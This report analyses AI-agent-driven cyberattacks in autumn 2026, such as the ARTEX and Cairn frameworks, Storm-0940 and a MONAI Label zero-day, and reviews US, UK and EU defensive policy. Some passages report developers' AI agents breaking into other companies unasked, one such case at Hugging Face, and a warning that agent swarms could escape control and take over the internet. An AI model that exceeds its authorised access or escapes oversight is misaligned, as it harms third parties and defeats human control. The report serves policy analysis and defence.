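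A person oversaw the operation and stepped in to steer the agents, for example towards administrators' passwords. The agents ran on DeepSeek and a commercial model that CrowdStrike had not identified.

In a single intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. That is 28 times the largest budget in AISI's tests with the security firm Irregular, although the comparison is loose because the agents reread the same notes many times and each rereading counts. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, the planning would still have cost only $140, or $28,000 in total if all 200 targets had needed as much.

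### Other groups and the breaches in Washington

On 25 November Microsoft named more users of ARTEX in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026). They include two Chinese state groups, Salt Typhoon, which broke into American telecoms companies, and Crystal Typhoon, as well as two North Korean groups that Microsoft calls Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. The groups used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as scanning networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. Microsoft can observe much of this activity through its own products, so its claim that these groups use the tool deserves some trust, but the claim reveals little about how much damage they did with it.

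The day before, The New York Times and the news site Nextgov had reported that hackers allegedly used ARTEX in attacks on the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses satellite images) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Nextgov described the breached system as unclassified, though such a system can still hold names, schedules and contacts that a foreign spy service would want. The claim that ARTEX was used in the breach rests on news reports, and neither the government nor Microsoft has publicly tied the breach to a particular group.

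CISA's notice of 30 November is more definite but less detailed. The agency said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX, a similar tool called Cairn, and other tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It would not say how many federal agencies were affected and named no attackers.

Several departments, including the Treasury, Transportation and Agriculture, disclosed breaches that autumn, but the public evidence does not support blaming ARTEX for all of them. Officials attributed most of the outages at Microsoft and federal agencies to technical faults rather than hacking, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

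The FBI warned in November that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Its second warning, on 5 December, described campaigns since October against government, police and other critical sectors worldwide. Neither warning named victims or culprits.

Attacks by agents were probably increasing quickly. CrowdStrike counted about 45 in September and 126 in October, with a day of the month still to go, but it was also learning to recognise these attacks. Security firms that help hacked companies told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. This comparison is more reliable because it doesn't depend on spotting AI, but it includes breaches in which AI played no part.

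### Did AI bring anything new?

CISA, Microsoft and CrowdStrike broadly agreed that the tools increase the speed and number of attacks but that the techniques are old. According to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, human hackers typically typed up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is a 37-fold increase in activity but not in results, because Storm-0940's agents made most of their password attempts on accounts that were already locked.

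ARTEX also doesn't hide its activity by default. Microsoft says the most reliable sign of it is a burst of many different requests in a short time. Users can change the internet address and other details that simple filters look for, but thousands of rapid requests are harder to disguise as a person's work. A group could slow the agents down to make them harder to notice, but it would lose some of the speed that helps make ARTEX attractive.

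The main evidence against the official answer comes from Cairn, another open-source framework, which its makers built for defenders. On 10 September Amazon's security team found a Cairn server that someone had left open without a password. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) reports that the server showed what the operator had asked for and what the agents had done over about 48 hours. The operator had given the agents internet addresses belonging to universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and told them to gain control of the machines.

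Much of it went badly. One attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours. In another, the agents tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords for over six hours without success (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*).

Then the agents came across a server running MONAI Label, a free program for marking up medical images. They found a flaw in how the program handled uploaded files, and went from studying its interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. They later took full control of the machine. The operator then sent the agents into a second university's network, and Amazon inferred that the attacker had used the same flaw there.

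Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, warning or mention of it, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). The program's developers evidently did not know about the flaw, though someone else might have. The developers have since published a warning that rates it critical and promised a fix in the next release (Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day*).

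This doesn't quite contradict CISA, because the flaw, though new, belonged to a familiar class, and MONAI Label has had far less scrutiny than Windows or Chrome. Kovacs (2026), in *Amazon*, and other reporters say the agents found the flaw autonomously, which seems right in the sense that the operator chose the target and the goal but not the steps. Claude had done something similar for GTG-1002 a year earlier.

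Even when every technique is old, the speed and scale of AI agents may change what attackers can do. Zero-days used to take experts a long time to find, so attackers saved them for valuable targets, and defenders of unimportant systems could mostly worry about known flaws. If an agent can find one in 11 minutes in whatever obscure program a target runs, installing updates promptly won't protect that target, because there is no update to install. Cairn's success is only one case, however, and the same agents failed at tasks that sound easier.

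### Attribution when everyone shares a tool

Groups that wrote their own malware tended to reuse it, so investigators could infer that two attacks with the same malware probably came from the same group. They can't make that inference from ARTEX, because a bank thief, Salt Typhoon and North Korean hackers all use it.

An attacker's use of ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool, was briefly a clue that they spoke Chinese, and CrowdStrike cited it as one sign that the bank hacker did. Suppose investigators start with even odds that an attacker speaks Chinese, and Chinese speakers are four times as likely as others to use ARTEX. Finding it on the attacker's server would raise the probability to 80%. Finding it would not change the odds once Chinese speakers and others were equally likely to use it, and in October Microsoft was already seeing users "from various regions".

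Working hours, one of Anthropic's clues to GTG-1002, are weaker evidence too, because agents can run all night while their operator sleeps.

Other evidence still helps identify attackers. Microsoft tied the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940 because internet addresses that ConnectWise had published matched those in Microsoft's investigations. Vapor Panda installed malware derived from ShadowPad, a program long associated with Chinese espionage. What attackers do with the data also helps distinguish spies from criminals. Spies rarely look for a Telegram group in which to sell it, but this test isn't conclusive because North Korea's groups both spy and steal money.

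Agents also leave a new kind of evidence, because their records show in plain language what the operator asked for. Investigators obtained such records from the bank hacker, the Cairn operator and Vapor Panda. In the first two cases the attacker had left a server open, which more careful operators won't do. Records are also easy to fake. Amazon linked the Cairn attacks to China with only moderate confidence. Part of the evidence was that the operator wrote in simplified Chinese and set the clock to Chinese time, and anyone who wanted to frame China could do both.

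Security companies' different names for hacking groups add to the confusion. CrowdStrike says Vapor Panda overlaps with a group that Trend Micro calls Earth Estries, and researchers have often linked Earth Estries with Salt Typhoon. Microsoft's report on Salt Typhoon and CrowdStrike's on Vapor Panda could therefore describe some of the same people.

On 8 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the ministry was not familiar with the bank attacks and that China consistently opposes and combats hacking. The ministry had given almost the same reply about GTG-1002. The denial is easy to believe in this case because CrowdStrike had accused a person in China, not the Chinese state, of theft. The denial has little bearing on Storm-0940, which Microsoft linked to the state two weeks later.

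This makes it hard for a government to decide how to respond. South Korea can ask Beijing to help find a thief, but in the case of Storm-0940, Beijing is itself a suspect. The victim of an ARTEX attack may not know in the first days which kind of attacker it faces.

### What American restrictions could have prevented

The US government's strictest measures in 2026 applied to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but no public account of these attacks mentions either model. The bank hacker mainly used V4.1-Flash, which, judging by its name, is one of DeepSeek's smaller, cheaper models. Vapor Panda also used DeepSeek, whose models no US order could have withdrawn.

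Restricting access to models could have had only a limited effect on these campaigns. If xAI had kept the bank hacker off Grok, the hacker would still have had DeepSeek and GLM. The unidentified commercial model that Vapor Panda used might be American, in which case its developer could have noticed the campaign and closed the account. That would probably have slowed the group down, but nobody has said how much of the work that model did.

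The indirect effects are harder to judge. American agencies say DeepSeek improved its models by distilling American ones. If so, blocking distillation earlier might have left the bank hacker with a worse model. But the hacker got in through a brokers' loan service and a mobile work system, and it isn't clear that breaking into them required a very good model.

The best defence of the restrictions is that the attacks could have been worse without them. Storm-0940 failed against most of its targets. OpenAI's GPT-6 models have beaten a hardened test network that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro could not, so agents running on them without safeguards might have broken into some of the organisations that kept Storm-0940 out. Keeping such models away from attackers may have prevented break-ins, but nobody can count how many.

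That protection is temporary, because ARTEX works with almost any model. When a better open-weight model comes out, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in November, an attacker can connect it to the same framework, and every copy of ARTEX becomes more dangerous without anyone changing its code.

Controls on the framework itself would have faced a similar problem. China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public, and ARTEX was public by the time China published them, eight days after the developer closed the project.

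## How governments are defending infrastructure against AI-driven attacks

Governments cannot recall a tool like ARTEX or the open-weight models that can run it, so they also have to make power companies, hospitals and banks harder to break into. They can require organisations to protect themselves, help pay for the protection or publish advice. Publishing advice is quickest, but a water utility with no security staff may be unable to follow it.

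### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

Finding a flaw doesn't by itself protect anyone. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, the software's maintainer has to write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and everyone who uses the software has to receive and install the fix. AI has sped up discovery more than the later steps. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that frontier models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

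By late May 2026, maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them through Project Glasswing, although many of those reports were still recent.

Security fixes spread slowly partly because products contain other people's software. If a free software library has a flaw, the manufacturer of a pump controller that uses it has to build the fix into its own product, test it and release an update. Until then, the utility that owns the pump has nothing to install, and it may not know that the controller contains the library.

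Organisations often take weeks to install security fixes. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report examined flaws that attackers were exploiting in internet-facing devices, such as the gateways that let staff work from home. Organisations had completely fixed only about 54% of them, and the median time to do so was 32 days. A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the new version with the old one to see what changed. If a model can turn that comparison into an exploit within a day, the typical organisation in Verizon's study would be exposed for about a month.

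The German Marshall Fund says that average fixing times fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread, but it gives no source. Even if that is right, growth in the number of flaws may have outweighed the faster fixing. In May 2026, Epoch AI's count of serious flaws across 21 large organisations was about 3.6 times its 2025 level. The average number of unfixed flaws equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average time taken to fix them. If flaws arrived 3.6 times as fast and took 53% as long to fix, an organisation would have, on average, about 1.9 times as many unfixed flaws as before.

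Most software flaws are never exploited, so defenders can do a lot by first fixing the ones attackers do use. In September 2026, Microsoft's monthly update covered nearly 1,000 flaws, and CISA warned that attackers were exploiting two. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said many infrastructure operators expected to be "crushed and overwhelmed with vulnerabilities" (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). AI can help defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but the fact that attackers aren't yet using a flaw is a weaker reason to delay fixing it when a model can write the exploit.

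Industrial equipment is the hardest to fix. Installing an update may mean stopping a turbine or a treatment plant, so operators often wait for a planned shutdown, which may be a year or more away. They may also need the manufacturer's approval, because an untested update could interfere with a safety system.

Some equipment will never get an update, so its owners have to protect it in other ways. In October 2026 hackers turned up the temperature of refrigeration units in French supermarkets and thawed the food. The units used old technology that nobody updated any more, and they were connected directly to the internet with default passwords. Richard Horne, who leads Britain's NCSC, said it was not an AI attack, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). The owners could have changed the passwords and taken the units off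 the open internet, which is much cheaper than replacing them.

### CISA's missing staff

American utilities would normally turn to CISA for help defending against AI-driven attacks. According to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026), nearly 1,000 of the agency's employees, almost a third of the total, have left or lost their jobs since President Trump took office in January 2025. Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to find out how the losses have affected CISA's work. They wrote that little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge.

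CISA has begun to rebuild. In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, promised to refill about 600 jobs, and in September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. Mullin also said that the agency was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". Taken literally, that means it has roughly 2,000 people and needs 4,000, so the 600 would fill less than a third of the gap.

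Experience is harder to replace than headcount. In October, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was preparing to leave the agency after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). She was leaving as AI greatly increased the amount of work her job involved.

CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix a flaw by a deadline, but it can generally only advise a private power company. A 2022 law will give it somewhat more power by requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, once CISA has issued the detailed rule. The agency was still finalising that rule in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

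Such reports would help CISA see a campaign as a whole and warn other companies, but they would help less against a very fast campaign. In several of the autumn attacks, the Chinese group Storm-0940 gained administrator-level access within three hours of first targeting an organisation. A report that arrives three days later may help organisations attacked late in the campaign, but it would be too late for those attacked soon after the first victim.

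The White House has put more emphasis on going after attackers. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, defended a private-sector hacking programme in which businesses help the government deter cybercrime (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). Disrupting criminals' operations could reduce attacks for a while, but it would leave the old controllers and default passwords in place, which is presumably why Cairncross also told organisations to concentrate on security basics.

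American infrastructure operators get access to the best AI models mainly through the developers' own programmes. Anthropic added power, water and healthcare organisations to Project Glasswing in June, but a utility that Anthropic turns down has no general right to use the model.

### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours more AI regulation, proposed adding AI as a seventeenth, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centres, specialised chips and the services that run models for customers. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) describes the argument that a handful of models now support services in many other sectors,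 so one successful attack could disrupt several at once. Iranian drones have already hit Amazon data centres.

The designation would give AI companies access to government help that is often free, including incident response, security software and intelligence about current threats. It would also affect which industries agencies help first when resources are short.

That second effect is a reason for caution, because AI developers are among the richest companies in the world and employ many security specialists, while CISA already has too few people for the sectors it serves. If the designation brought no new staff, the agency might protect Anthropic's data centres and have less help to give rural water systems. But a thief who stole a frontier model's weights could use them against every other sector, so protecting the weights also protects the water systems. The proposal makes more sense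 if developers have to accept security duties in return for the help.

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicts that departments will fight over which of them should lead.

### Britain's forecast for 2028

Launching the NCSC's annual report on 3 November 2026, Horne said Britain would probably face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. The report predicts that Russia and China will use AI routinely and calls Chinese activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to Britain. Horne warned leaders who had "got away with tech on the cheap" that they might have to explain empty shelves and power cuts.

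Horne's forecast is plausible if he meant attacks that cause physical disruption, as his examples suggest, though it may be hard to tell afterwards whether it came true. No public case appears to show AI causing such disruption yet. If he meant any intrusion that uses AI, 2028 looks late, because CISA said four weeks after the forecast that it had already responded to such incidents at American infrastructure organisations.

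The NCSC also thinks AI is more likely to help attackers use familiar methods on a larger scale than to find new flaws. Most of the autumn attacks fit this pattern, though the agents in the Cairn case found what Amazon believes was a zero-day. The agency therefore mostly recommends ordinary precautions, such as keeping devices up to date, limiting who has administrator access and backing up important data.

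The more ambitious British idea is Cyber Shield, an NCSC blueprint for teams of AI agents that defend systems in real time. "Red" agents would attack a network to find its weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend it. In principle, this could shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it, because the same system could find the flaw, block the route to it and check that the block works.

A mistaken block is more dangerous in a treatment plant, where it might stop the chlorine, than in an office network, where it might stop email for an hour. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier AI tools are still unreliable, hard to validate and hard to build safely into working systems. Cyber Shield would probably have to start with agents that recommend changes for a person to approve, which would lose some of the speed that makes it attractive.

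British law imposes duties that the NCSC cannot. Regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, water and health, to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends these duties to data centres and to larger companies that manage other organisations' IT. It requires a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Including IT management companies looks sensible after the ConnectWise breach.

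The bill still leaves out much of the economy. A cyberattack in 2025 cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million in direct losses and also hit its suppliers, but the bill does not cover car factories or supermarkets. When the refrigeration attacks spread, NCSC staff worked through the night to contact British organisations with the same equipment. The response was impressive for one product, but staff could hardly repeat it for hundreds of products a month.

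### What the EU requires

The EU relies on legal duties more than Britain or the United States does. Its NIS2 directive covers 18 sectors, including energy, water, health, food and some manufacturing, and generally applies to medium-sized and large organisations. They must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and have a process for dealing with software flaws. Managers must approve and oversee the security measures. After a significant incident, organisations must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For the most important organisations, each country must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

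NIS2 sets no general deadline for installing security fixes. That is sensible for a power station, where a rushed update can do more harm than the flaw, but it also lets a slow company argue that its delay was reasonable. Enforcement depends on national laws, which governments had until October 2024 to pass. In May 2025, the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully done so.

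A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will generally require manufacturers to provide security updates for at least five years. Its main requirements are due to apply from December 2027. The law should eventually reduce the number of products like the French refrigeration units. It will do little for equipment already in place, and five years is short for a controller that a utility expects to use for 20.

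The Commission's July 2026 Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence deals with testing models and getting secure access to them. A hospital can face a fine for ignoring NIS2, but the plan does not commit American developers to offering their best models to European hospitals. The EU can therefore compel organisations to defend themselves more easily than it can supply them with the best tools.

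### Banks and network separation

Financial regulators have unusually strong powers, because they can inspect a bank and order it to fix the problems they find. American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. EU rules that have applied since January 2025 require the most important financial institutions to undergo a realistic simulated attack at least every three years. That interval looks long now, because if the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling at the rate AISI estimates, every 4.7 months, it will double seven or eight times between tests.

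American regulators have also had to worry about their own systems. In late November, hackers got into some of the systems of FinCEN, the Treasury unit that tracks financial crime. A week later, senior officials from four financial regulators assured Congress that they were vigilant, according to Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. One of the four, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had published a framework in November for supervising banks' use of AI and was checking its own public websites for weaknesses. The Federal Reserve said it was working closely with banks to understand how they use AI to find and fix flaws. Such conversations can spread good practice, but they are not enough for a bank that lacks access to a good model.

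After hackers wiped computers at banks and broadcasters in 2013, South Korean regulators made financial companies separate their internal networks from the internet. This keeps an intruder who takes over an employee's web browser from having a direct path to the bank's core systems, but it also makes it hard for the bank to send internal code or security records to a closed AI model on a foreign company's servers. In August 2024 the Financial Services Commission published a plan to loosen the rule in stages, starting with exceptions for generative AI and cloud software.

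The breaches of autumn 2026 can support arguments both for and against network separation. The hacker seems to have entered through services that had to be reachable from outside, such as one that loan brokers use, so separation did not keep customers' data safe. It may still have kept the hacker out of more important systems, in which case removing it would have made things worse. As a compromise, banks could run an open-weight model inside the separated network, giving up some capability but keeping their data inside.

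### Evidence that AI helps defenders

The best early test of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA. In the final, in August 2025, teams' systems had to find and fix flaws in real open-source software without human help. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and correctly fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and supplied 11 fixes for such flaws.

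The contest matters here because it tested fixing software flaws as well as finding them. It did not cover the later steps of persuading a busy maintainer to accept a fix and a factory to install it. The finalists were also specialist teams that had spent two years on their systems.

AI has sometimes helped defenders fix flaws before attackers could use them. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, only attackers had known about the flaw, and SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone could use it.

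They also cite IBM's 2024 study of data breaches, in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. This is weaker evidence, because these organisations are probably better run in other ways too. Security companies say that AI has cut the time they need to investigate an incident from hours to minutes, but they are describing a service they sell.

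Evidence from 2026 is more relevant to current models. In Mosk's comparison, firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws without taking longer to fix them. In late October, governments and companies rushed to install updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites depend on. In theory, an attacker could have used the flaws to take control of a web server without a password.

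It was clearly better for defenders to find those flaws first. But the owners of a huge number of websites then had to install fixes urgently, and many small organisations have nobody to do that. AI therefore helps defenders most where the same organisation writes the software, finds the flaw and installs the fix, as a large cloud company does.

### Organisations with little money

Murphy and Stone made a more pessimistic argument in 2025, which Woodward and Rogoyski adopt. It concerns "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software, employ few security specialists and install updates slowly. Many have escaped serious attacks because they weren't worth a skilled hacker's time. For example, if an attack on a small clinic succeeds once in 20 attempts and earns a criminal £10,000 when it does, each attempt is worth £500 on average. The criminal will leave the clinic alone if an attempt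 takes £2,000 of skilled labour, but the clinic becomes a target if an AI agent can do it for £65.

Murphy and Stone add that attackers with AI will exploit new flaws sooner. A slow organisation that catches up with today's best defenders may therefore still be too slow.

This argument is strong, but it gives too little weight to the protection small organisations get from large ones. A clinic whose email runs in Microsoft's cloud gets Microsoft's fixes automatically. The argument applies fully to equipment that organisations have to maintain themselves, and water utilities have a lot of it.

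Essential services could also have someone else run the AI for them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidised access to the company's cyber models and products, training and technical support for these services around the world. Hospitals, schools and water utilities often can't operate the models themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach smaller operators through security companies and other intermediaries, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*.

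Working through an intermediary is probably the most realistic way to help a utility with two IT staff. It also concentrates risk, because an intermediary with access to 500 utilities is a much better target than any one of them. Storm-0940 exploited this kind of access through ConnectWise's backup service.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, says that defenders have a brief "defender's window" in which AI can give them an advantage, before strong hacking abilities become widely available. It says governments should require AI developers, the companies that host models, and the businesses and people who use them to secure the systems they control. It also calls for giving defenders more advanced AI and for acting on old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

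OpenAI would benefit commercially from much of this. Public money for AI defences would partly pay for its products, and the $1 billion consists largely of things it sells at prices it sets. Its own models had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave it a reason to look responsible. But the blueprint also proposes duties for developers, including OpenAI, and its point about maintenance is right regardless of OpenAI's interests.

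The window for defenders to prepare may be too short for the organisations that most need it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind frontier models, attackers will get any given ability within that time, but a utility can easily take longer to approve a budget.

### Old controls or new laws?

Some security experts think the danger is exaggerated. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), several argue that established controls can largely contain AI agents. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, lists monitoring what agents do, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, rejected a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Martin said the warning did not explain how the swarm would survive or escape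 law enforcement.

These experts were mainly discussing agents that escape from their developers, who can be expected to have good controls, whereas a state attacker chooses victims who lack them. Much of the argument still applies to state attacks. Simple account lockouts stopped nearly all of Storm-0940's password guesses in one campaign. It is harder to explain why so many organisations still lack such measures after decades of advice. Witnesses told the House Committee on Homeland Security that AI defences will work well only if state and local bodies improve their basic security.

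Congress has focused more on AI developers. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). In November, members of both parties had outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would make AI companies publish and follow safety frameworks or face civil penalties. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted compulsory testing for dangerous hacking abilities before release.

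Eric Burlison, a Republican, first wanted to know where existing laws fall short, and pointed out that a rule that takes two or three years to write may be out of date by the time it is finished. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, also reports that members suggested current law might be enough. One known difficulty is that the main American anti-hacking law requires intent, and in many of the cases where developers' AI agents broke into other companies, nobody had asked them to.

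Either approach could make American developers more careful, but it would do little about foreign groups running DeepSeek and would not fund replacement controllers for water utilities.

Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology raised the problem of the government's own readiness at the same hearing. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), he asks Congress to "shore up our institutions" before a coming storm, citing three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage. CISA's vacancies support his argument, as does its failure so far to finish a reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022. Congress could fund the staff and press the agency to finish the rule without settling how to regulate AI.
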